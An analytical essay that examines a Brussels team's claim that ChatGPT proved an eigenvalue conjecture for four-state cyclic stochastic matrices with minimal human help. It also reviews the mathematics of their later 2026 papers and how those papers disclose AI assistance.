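A month before the release, the organisers of First Proof had used a strict standard of autonomy that allowed no expert involvement. The Brussels proof fails that standard because specialists wrote the prompts, judged the objections and read the final text. VUB's phrase "minimal human intervention" is easier to defend, since VUB applied it to the structure of the proof and not to the checking.

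Version A, the first full draft, is the best evidence for that phrase. It already has the angle criterion, the two regimes, the extreme list (U, m, m, m), the identity that leads to G and a proof of the converse. Its four lemmas reappear in the same order in the May 2026 paper. Verbeken and colleagues credit the model with supplying this structure early. Between Version A and Version D, people mostly contributed local checks and repairs, involving a sign, the range of an angle and an endpoint, none of which required a new idea.

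But the hint already contained much of that structure. The model's roadmap follows, step by step, Verbeken and colleagues' summary of Dmitriev and Dynkin's method. The authors also write that the prompt that produced the detailed outline "drew on our knowledge of the classical literature". They had already given the model the theorem, which specified the exact region to aim for.

Version A was not yet a complete proof, because one of its lemmas rests on a false inequality. At that stage the model had helped produce a promising argument with a gap, and people decided that the gap was real and that the repair was good. If a supervisor gives a doctoral student a statement to prove and a 1946 paper to imitate, then sends back three drafts with corrections, the student may well deserve most of the credit for the proof, but nobody would say the student had worked autonomously.

 

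Verbeken and colleagues write that Verbeken "co-constructed the proof" with the two ChatGPT versions, but they don't say how many replies went into Version A or how much he edited them. They also report no direct test of autonomy, such as giving the same two prompts to a number of fresh chats without further help and counting the complete proofs. On the existing evidence, it is accurate to say that the proof was "co-constructed" but not that ChatGPT produced it "autonomously".

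The claim to be among the first holds up better. The February paper offers only "early evidence", and its introduction cites a series of earlier AI results. Barreto and Price had also solved an Erdős problem with a commercial model in January. Verbeken and colleagues claim a narrower contribution, an account of work done with a ChatGPT subscription in which outsiders can follow the revisions from draft to draft. Given the earlier results, "first time" is wrong, but "one of the first" is fair if one reads "independently" loosely.

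### Creativity and training data

In the release, Ginis said that people often think the creativity of these systems is "fundamentally limited to reformulations of their training data", and that he was glad to "dispel that misconception with our work as well".

He has a point. The conjecture was open, so the model could not have looked up a proof. The 1946 method also doesn't supply the details that this family of matrices needs, such as the threshold 3m + M = 2π, the polynomial N, or the identity that connects N to Ran and Teng's G. Those had to be worked out for the 4-cycle. Much of what mathematicians publish adapts a known method to a new case, so if that is mere reformulation, much of their work is too.

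Yet Verbeken and colleagues list a lack of novelty as the study's first limitation, since the model did not introduce "a fundamentally new method". The model could also have learned the proof's ingredients from existing work. Dmitriev and Dynkin's paper has existed in English since 1972, in an appendix to a McGill University master's thesis, and the inequalities of Jensen and Karamata are standard. The team had also told the model which method to use, so the study is a poor test of whether the model could have found one itself.

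The case is therefore evidence against the view that language models can only repeat theorems someone has already proved. It provides little evidence about whether they can invent methods. A rerun without the hint would have been a better test even of whether the model could choose the right existing method.

### The theorem of 7 May

The promised mathematics paper appeared on 7 May 2026, written by Vagenende, Verbeken, Algaba and Guerry. For 4-cycle matrices whose parameters α1 to α4 are all at least 0 and less than 1, Vagenende and colleagues prove that the spectral region consists of

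- all a + ib with 0 ≤ a < 1, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≥ 0,
- and all real numbers from −1 to 1.

Conjecture 20 has strict inequalities, a > 0 and G > 0, because its parameters are strictly between 0 and 1. The paper does not spell out this last step, but it follows quickly from the lemma on the finite maximum. If G were 0, the maximum of Ψ would be 0, and Ψ reaches its maximum only when at least three of the angles equal m. Three of the parameters would then be 0, which the conjecture excludes. If a were 0, every angle would be 90° and all four parameters would be 0.

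The paper is much shorter than Version D. One cut is a clear improvement, because the product equation now follows directly from the characteristic equation of the matrix. Other cuts undo some of the work of the referee passes. In the tight-regime lemma, Vagenende and colleagues square two inequalities without first noting that both sides are positive, and they replace a comparison of angles with one of tangents without stating the range of the angles. They also state the identity |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² G without deriving it. These steps are all valid, but Version D is more helpful to a reader who wants to check them.

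### A shorter converse

The biggest change is in the converse, the claim that every point strictly inside the region is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix. The new proof mixes a matrix with the identity matrix I, which describes a chain that never moves. Take a 4-cycle matrix A and a number l that is greater than 0 and at most 1, and form

(1−l)I + lA.

At each tick, this chain makes a move according to A with probability l and otherwise stays where it is. If Af = μf, then multiplying f by the new matrix gives (1−l)f + lμf. The scores in f therefore still work, with the new eigenvalue

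1 − l + lμ.

As l falls from 1 towards 0, this number moves in a straight line from μ towards 1. The mixture is always a 4-cycle matrix, because these chains can already stay in place and mixing only multiplies the probability of leaving each state, 1 − αk, by l. So if μ is in the spectral region, the whole segment from μ to 1 is too. This property is called star-convexity with respect to 1.

For example, the chain that moves on at every tick has i as an eigenvalue. Mixing this chain equally with the identity sets all four parameters to 1/2 and moves i to 0.5 + 0.5i. Other values of l give the rest of the right edge. The original chain also has the eigenvalue −1, and mixing moves it along the real axis to cover the interval from −1 to 1.

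For a point λ strictly inside the region, Vagenende and colleagues extend the ray from 1 through λ until it meets Ran and Teng's curve at a point μ. A matrix whose only nonzero diagonal entry is the first has μ as an eigenvalue, and a weighted average of that matrix and the identity has λ as an eigenvalue.

The paper assumes without proof that the ray meets the curve beyond λ, but this is easy to prove. If λ = a + ib, the ray reaches the imaginary axis at height b/(1−a), which is less than 1 because a + b < 1. At height y on that axis, G equals y⁴ − y², which is negative for y between 0 and 1. Since G is positive at λ and negative where the ray meets the axis, it is 0 somewhere in between.

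For 0.3 + 0.4i, the ray meets the curve at about 0.163 + 0.478i. That number is an eigenvalue of the matrix with α1 ≈ 0.888 and the other parameters 0. To move it back to 0.3 + 0.4i, l must be about 0.837. The first parameter then becomes 1 − 0.837 × 0.112, or about 0.906, and the other three become 1 − 0.837, or about 0.163. The angle method gave the same four parameters for this point.

Version D instead relies on Ψ changing sign between two lists of angles, and outside the tight regime it needs the feasibility lemma to supply the list where Ψ is positive. The sign change shows that suitable parameters exist, but finding them means solving an equation along the path between the lists. In the new proof, a point on the curve gives them directly.

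It also makes the feasibility lemma unnecessary. The May paper still includes the lemma, with its repaired proof, as Lemma 6.4, but no later step depends on it. The first error the team had called "correctness-critical" was in a part of the argument that the final proof could have left out.

The centre of the star has to be 1 in this family. *Spectrally Complete Subsets and Eigenvalue Regions of classes of Stochastic Matrices* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), the abstract of a talk at Virginia Tech on 21 May, describes such regions as typically star-shaped about 0. For unrestricted stochastic matrices, mixing in a matrix whose rows are all the same can pull an eigenvalue towards 0. But on the 4-cycle, mixing in such a matrix would allow forbidden jumps between states. The number 0.5i, halfway from i to 0, is not in the region, because G is −0.1875 there.

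### Where the new argument came from

The team already knew about star-convexity. Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry had covered it in *Star-Convexity of the Eigenvalue Regions for Stochastic Matrices and Certain Subclasses* in June 2025, eight months before the preprint. Still, all four drafts use the longer converse, and the May paper does not cite the earlier article.

The switch probably came late. In the 7 May version, the road map near the start still describes Section 8 as using the signs of Ψ and the connectedness of P, the set of permitted angle lists. That is the argument for the converse in Version D, whereas Section 8 now contains the straight-line argument. The mismatch may confuse readers but does not affect the proof.

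The paper does not identify who proposed the change. Given the 2025 article, one of its three writers probably did, but a model could also have suggested it. If it was one of the three, the most substantial improvement to the structure after Version A came from a person, and from outside the method the team had recommended to ChatGPT.

### "Partial assistance"

Vagenende and colleagues write in their introduction that they developed the proof "with partial assistance from a large language model". They say they mention this "only as a disclosure" and refer readers to the February paper for the workflow and the role of human verification. ChatGPT's name appears only in the reference list, in the February paper's title.

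This wording and the headline about autonomous proofs appeared less than eight weeks apart, and two of the people quoted in the release, Verbeken and Algaba, co-wrote the paper. "Partial assistance" is closer to the record than the headline, but it somewhat understates the role of a model that the same team credited with the overall strategy.

The proof had apparently not appeared in a journal by 13 September 2026. Verbeken and Ginis still cited it as a preprint that day, although their reference list gives the volume and page numbers of another 2026 paper by three of the same authors. Their paper derives the spectral region for rings of three or more states. The four-state case provides a second proof of the theorem, although Verbeken worked on both proofs.

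## How the human share changed by December 2026

In a March press release, VUB asked whether vibe-proving would go from tool to near-autonomy as quickly as vibe-coding had. The Brussels group's later work partly answers this. Between June and November 2026, Verbeken and Ginis wrote at least seven more papers on the eigenvalues of stochastic matrices, most of them with a short statement about the AI models they had used. By November they had left the checking software for one project entirely to a model. They do not credit a model with a whole proof in any of these statements.

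### From four states to any number

The May theorem describes a ring of four states. Verbeken and Ginis extended it to rings of every length in a paper that they released in June and revised in September. For n states, the eigenvalue equation still sets one product equal to another,

(λ−α1)(λ−α2)…(λ−αn) = (1−α1)(1−α2)…(1−αn),

and the angles u1 to un must still add up to a whole number of full turns. With four states that number is always one, but five angles can add up to two full turns, with an average of 144°. Since every angle is below 180°, the sum can in general be k full turns for any whole number k from 1 up to, but not including, n/2.

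The four-state argument carries over almost unchanged for each k. By Jensen's inequality, Ψ is smallest when every angle is 360°k/n, which means all states wait with the same probability. This minimum is at most 0 exactly when M is at least 90° + 180°k/n. For four states the threshold is 135°, which is the old condition a + b ≤ 1. These equal-waiting chains produce a straight segment from 1 to the nth root of unity at angle 360°k/n. The maximum of Ψ, where it exists, again comes from a chain that can wait in only one state. Those chains produce a curve from the same root of unity to 0. The segment, the curve and the real axis between 0 and 1 enclose one piece of the region.

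With five or more states, there are several overlapping pieces. For n = 5, one piece has a corner at the root of unity at 72° and the other at the root at 144°. Starting from 1, the outer boundary follows the first segment to the root at 72°, then turns back along the first curve until it meets the second segment at about 0.217 + 0.254i. It follows that segment out to the root at 144° and returns to 0 along the second curve. The rest of the first curve is inside the second piece, so it is not part of the boundary.

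The meeting point is an eigenvalue of two very different chains. One chain has a probability of about 0.567 of staying in its current state at each step, whichever of the five states it is in. The other has a probability of about 0.990 of staying in one particular state and always leaves the other four.

The possible real eigenvalues depend on whether n, the number of states, is even or odd. If n is odd and λ is zero or negative, the left side of the product equation has an odd number of factors, all zero or negative, so it cannot equal the right side, which is always positive. The real eigenvalues of a ring with an odd number of states are therefore greater than 0 and at most 1, while a ring with an even number can have any real eigenvalue from −1 to 1.

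Ran and Teng's polynomial also has a counterpart for every n. Solving the equation for a chain with one waiting state gives

α = (λⁿ − 1)/(λⁿ⁻¹ − 1),

and α has to be real. After removal of the factors b and |λ − 1|², this condition becomes a polynomial equation of degree 2n − 4 in a and b. For n = 4 the polynomial is G. For longer rings its zero curve includes points inside the region, which is why Verbeken and Ginis describe the boundary by angles and use the polynomial only for calculation.

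In the September version they also examined how much the method depends on the ring. They considered a chain that leaves a central state along one of two parallel paths of equal length, then returns. If matching states on the two paths have the same waiting probability, the nonreal eigenvalues are those of a ring, and the only change to the region is that it always contains 0. If the waiting probabilities differ, the equation contains a sum of two products. The angle of that sum can't be found by adding the angles of the factors, so the criterion behind the February proof no longer applies. The team's hint to ChatGPT was good partly because a ring has only one route around it.

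The closing declarations in the earlier version of the paper include no AI statement. In the September version, Verbeken and Ginis write that ChatGPT 5.5 assisted with "proof organization and exposition", typesetting and plotting code, and that ChatGPT 6 Astra helped with rewriting. Verbeken also thanks Vagenende, whose four-state paper he calls the starting point. The generalisation therefore looks mainly human, although "proof organization" could mean anything from reordering lemmas to proposing that each k have its own piece.

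### A conjecture with one false endpoint

The July paper concerns matrices instead of regions. The characteristic polynomial of a matrix is the polynomial whose roots are its eigenvalues. Kirkland and Šmigoc had constructed stochastic matrices with the characteristic polynomial

x^y (x^q − β)^d − α^d, where β = 1 − α and n = qd + y,

which has a root on the boundary of Karpelevich's region. They conjectured that their construction gives every stochastic matrix with this polynomial, apart from renumbering the states. Mathematicians call polynomials of this form Type III, one of four types that describe the boundary. Verbeken and Ginis (2026), in *The Type III realisation conjecture of Kirkland and Šmigoc*, proved the conjecture for 0 < α ≤ 1 and showed that it fails at α = 0.

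For α strictly between 0 and 1, earlier results show that each state has at most two possible moves, either one step forward round a ring or q − 1 steps back. A backward move followed by q − 1 forward moves closes a loop of q states. The weight of a loop is the product of the probabilities along it, and these weights determine the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial.

The smallest case has five states, with q = 2, d = 2 and y = 1. The polynomial is then

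x⁵ − 2βx³ + β²x − α².

The second coefficient means that the two-state loops have a total weight of 2β. Let S be the sum of the products of the weights of every pair of these loops with no state in common. The third coefficient means that S minus the weight of any four-state loops is β², so S is at least β².

It also cannot be larger. Five states are too few for three separate two-state loops, and a weighted form of Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks, then makes β² the maximum. The maximum occurs only when the loops form two groups of weight β each, and two loops overlap exactly when they are in the same group. Similarly, two numbers that add up to 2β have the product β² only if both are β.

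The remaining step turns the weights into probabilities. If the states in one group that can step back have forward probabilities u1, u2 and so on, the loop weights add up to

(1−u1) + u1(1−u2) + u1u2(1−u3) + …,

where all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving 1 minus the product of the u's. This must equal β, so the product is α, as Kirkland and Šmigoc had required. The same argument works for every d.

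A small five-state chain gives a counterexample at α = 0. States 1 and 2 always move to each other, states 3 and 4 do the same, and state 5 always moves to state 1. The characteristic polynomial is x(x² − 1)², as the formula requires. But the chain has no loop through all five states, which the construction always includes.

Verbeken and Ginis include no AI statement in this paper. That does not show that they worked on the Type III proof without AI, particularly since the n-cycle paper had no such statement until it was revised. In both this paper and a companion paper on Type II polynomials, *Stochastic realisers of non-degenerate full-degree Type II reduced Ito polynomials* (2026), they thank Carlo Emerencia for careful proofreading that made the manuscript "substantially better".

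### A new proof of Karpelevich's theorem

In September, Verbeken and Ginis returned to Karpelevich's theorem, which underlies the whole subject. They had already described his original argument as "technically opaque", and they gave a self-contained replacement in *A proof of the Karpelevič theorem via invariant polygons* (2026).

It starts from Dmitriev and Dynkin's criterion that multiplication by a nonreal eigenvalue z of an n×n stochastic matrix sends some polygon with at most n vertices into itself. Suppose z is as far from 0 as its angle allows, and the polygon has as few vertices as possible for that z. Then every vertex must land on the polygon's boundary. If one landed strictly inside, another stochastic matrix would have an eigenvalue at the same angle but farther from 0.

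Verbeken and Ginis follow the vertices of a well-chosen polygon from one image to the next until each path lands inside a side. Every path gives an equation, and multiplying the equations together removes the vertices. What remains has the form

z^e (z^q−β1)(z^q−β2)…(z^q−βm) = (1−β1)(1−β2)…(1−βm),

where the whole numbers e, q and m depend on the angle of z.

This is close to the equation for a ring, with z^q in place of λ and an extra power of z. The four-state argument then applies again, and by Jensen's inequality z is farthest from 0 when all the β's are equal. The team cites its n-cycle paper for this convexity step.

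The region K4 gives a concrete case. Along the last part of its upper boundary, from the cube root of 1 to −1, the equation is

(λ²−β1)(λ²−β2) = (1−β1)(1−β2)λ.

Setting both β's equal to 1 − s gives (λ² − 1 + s)² = s²λ, the boundary curve that Karpelevich's theorem specifies there.

The combination of an angle sum and a convex function, which ChatGPT had adapted to four-state rings, also helped prove a much more general theorem. Obtaining the product equation was harder. On a ring it follows immediately from the determinant, but for the general theorem it took a long geometric argument that builds on Karpelevich's strategy.

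Verbeken and Ginis write that they developed the manuscript with ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as "research companions", using both to explore proof strategies, alternative approaches and connections between ideas. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to help rewrite the text, draw diagrams and run computational checks. This is a broader role than the one described in the n-cycle statement, but they do not say which strategy came from which model, or whether the successful one came from a model.

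### Choosing what to study

*The Eigenvalue Region of a Family of Markov Chains* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), another September paper, determines the complete eigenvalue region for a family of almost entirely deterministic chains with 2q states, for every q from 2 upwards. The states are arranged in two rows of q. The chain moves along each row with certainty and makes a random choice only at the end of a row. From the end of the first row, it returns to the start of either row. From the end of the second, it goes back to the start of that row or to any state in the first.

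With q = 2 there are four states, so the family can be compared with K4. Its nonreal eigenvalues never have a positive real part, while those of a four-state ring never have a negative real part. The family's upper boundary coincides with that of K4 from i to −1, and rings with equal waiting cover the remaining segment from 1 to i. Together the two families reach the whole nonreal boundary of K4, but they do not fill its interior, since 0.05 + 0.5i belongs to neither.

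The authors used ChatGPT 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to brainstorm, organise, draft and revise the original manuscript. They then used GPT 6, through Codex, for a rewrite that included comparing the result with the literature. Brainstorming can affect what a paper is about, but the statement includes no example of an idea that came from the brainstorming.

The October paper, *Spectra of stochastic matrices with a Toeplitz interior* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), is about n×n stochastic matrices whose first m and last m rows are free. The middle rows form a Toeplitz matrix, which has the same entry all along each diagonal. Within the middle, each row is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Verbeken and Ginis asked how many free rows the family needs to reach every eigenvalue in Karpelevich's region.

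For n ≥ 3 the answer is m = (n−1)/4, rounded up. With nine states, m is 2, so four free rows are enough and the other five can keep the pattern. But reproducing every possible complete list of eigenvalues requires m to be n/2, rounded down, which leaves at most one patterned row and so removes the restriction.

The nine-state case shows why fewer free rows would fail. One boundary curve of Karpelevich's region ends at −1. If the family contained that curve, the matrix at the curve's end would have −1 as an eigenvalue with multiplicity at least 4. A matrix of odd size whose rows all follow the pattern never has the eigenvalue −1, and changing 2m of its rows can introduce −1 with multiplicity at most 2m. So 2m must be at least 4.

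Verbeken and Ginis write that discussions with AI tools "led to the idea of using a Toeplitz interior". The models thus contributed to the choice of matrices, whereas choosing the problem had been a human task in the February division of labour. Verbeken and Ginis also write that the main mathematical ideas originated with them and developed through talks and discussions at the ILAS 2026 meeting, a linear algebra conference. GPT-6 Astra helped to develop arguments and close gaps in the proofs, while Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, helped with rewriting, figures and numerical checks.

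### Leaving the checker to a model

The November paper addresses an older and harder question. The rows and columns of a doubly stochastic matrix all sum to 1. For each k up to N, the kth roots of unity are the corners of a regular polygon, and every point of that polygon is an eigenvalue of some N×N doubly stochastic matrix. In the 1960s Perfect and Mirsky asked whether any other eigenvalues are possible, and for N = 5 they are.

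In *Eigenvalues of doubly stochastic matrices in large orders*, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) proved that the polygons give the whole region for every N ≥ 450. They also determined the full region at N = 5 and showed that there are no extra eigenvalues at N = 6. Their results do not cover N from 7 to 449.

An example with six states shows how the column condition limits the multiplier. The states have scores 1, i, −1, −i, 1/2 and −1/2. If only the rows have to sum to 1, a suitable matrix can multiply every score by i. If the columns must also sum to 1 and the multiplier is ti, the states with scores 1 and 1/2 need expected scores of ti and ti/2, whose imaginary parts add up to 3t/2. Only the score i has a positive imaginary part, and the entries in that state's column sum to 1. So 3t/2 is at most 1, and t is at most 2/3 for these scores.

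The proof for large N starts with an exact formula for the variance of the score one step later, added up over all starting states. When the scores are scaled so that the squares of their absolute values add up to 1, this total is 1 − |λ|² for an eigenvalue λ. The polygon with N corners contains a disk of radius cos(π/N), so an eigenvalue outside all the polygons would make the total less than sin²(π/N). At N = 450 this is less than 0.00005, and the chain would have to be almost deterministic.

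A doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutations, each of which sends no two states to the same place. With so little variance, most of these permutations must come close to rotating the scores by the angle of λ. If a clear gap separates an outer ring of scores from the rest, the permutations mostly keep the ring intact, and counting their turns shows that λ lies inside one of the polygons after all. Without such a gap, the scores spread over many thin rings. Verbeken and Ginis follow a randomly chosen state through a quarter turn and show that the rings contain too few scores for the state to complete the turn within the permitted variance.

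Their pencil-and-paper version of this argument works for N ≥ 10³⁰. At N = 450 its estimates are useless, because the gap they allow is larger than the range of the squared distances from 0. Lowering the threshold took more detailed estimates and a finite list of inequalities for a computer to check.

According to the AI statement, discussions with ChatGPT Pro 6 helped the authors find inequalities for the pencil-and-paper proof. GPT 6.2 Ultra wrote the verification software and generated the certificates for all the computer-assisted results "fully autonomously". The authors checked both the software and the certificates.

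A certificate here is a piece of algebra that is hard to find but easy to verify. For example, you can prove that x² − 2x + 3 is always positive by writing it as (x−1)² + 2, and check this by expanding. The certificates for N = 5 and N = 6 work the same way, with much larger expressions. For N = 6 the program checks 87 of them. For N ≥ 450 the program uses exact fractions where possible and interval arithmetic for quantities such as sines.

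Verbeken and colleagues had recommended such tools in February, and a model wrote them nine months later. The programs are in the paper's supplement, so readers can rerun the calculations.

Somebody still has to check that the program tests the inequalities the proof needs, over the full range of every parameter. Missing a case in the program is as damaging as missing one in the text. A proof assistant would have exposed a missing case, but the team did not put the argument into one. They write that they checked the software but do not explain how.

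### Why the disclosures are hard to compare

In these statements, arranged by date, the models' tasks run from exposition in the n-cycle paper, through proof strategies and the repair of gaps, to autonomous programming in November. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the statements are only a few sentences long and none links to a transcript or to a draft with its errors marked. The February paper, by contrast, studied the process itself, with seven chats and four drafts.

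A reader who saw only the phrase "partial assistance" from the May paper would not have guessed that the team credited ChatGPT with the overall strategy of the Ran–Teng proof. The phrase "helped develop arguments" in the Toeplitz paper is similarly vague and could refer to a routine inequality or to the central idea.

The statements also leave out the failures. The February drafts show errors, but nothing comparable exists for the later papers, so nobody outside the group can tell whether GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than ChatGPT-5.2 or whether its members got quicker at spotting them.

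Two people produced a complete theorem for rings, a new proof of a classical result and a partial answer to a question from the 1960s within about six months. Faster models probably helped, but the two already knew the field well, and several of the papers reuse one another's methods. The record doesn't include the working hours needed to estimate how much the models helped.

The clearest change is the claim of autonomy in November, which covers a well-defined task with an output that people could inspect and run. That resembles vibe-coding more than vibe-proving, because the model worked alone where a program could test the result. The authors were still involved in the prose arguments.

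### Who did what in other projects

In October 2026, about seven months after the VUB team asked its question, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Most of them came from a single prompt, which left no room for the loop of refereeing and repair used in Brussels. For those results, the search for a proof had become close to autonomous.

In November, the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song published a paper on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a whole network with the lowest total weight. AI had generated the ideas, and the three researchers verified and simplified them. This nearly reversed the roles in the Ran–Teng project, where the team had supplied the method and the model had worked out the details. Humans still had to check the argument and make it understandable, which takes specialists. Liam Price had depended on specialists' help because he could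 not verify his own Erdős solutions.

A proof assistant can relieve specialists of much of the checking. Google DeepMind's formal proof search solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. In a formal search, software rejects every proof with an invalid step, so no mathematician has to read through failed proofs to find the valid ones. This directly addresses the verification bottleneck the Brussels team described, at least for problems that someone can state formally.

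Formal checking can also be slow. Dan Abramov's Lean proof of a conjecture by the mathematician John Conway took a month. Once such a proof is complete, other people only need to check the definitions and the final statement, because Lean has checked the intermediate steps.

However, Lean may accept a proof that nobody can explain. The 2027 rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, address this by requiring authors to explain their work on video. A speaker who has only copied an argument from a model will find it hard to explain convincingly, though the video doesn't replace checking the proof.
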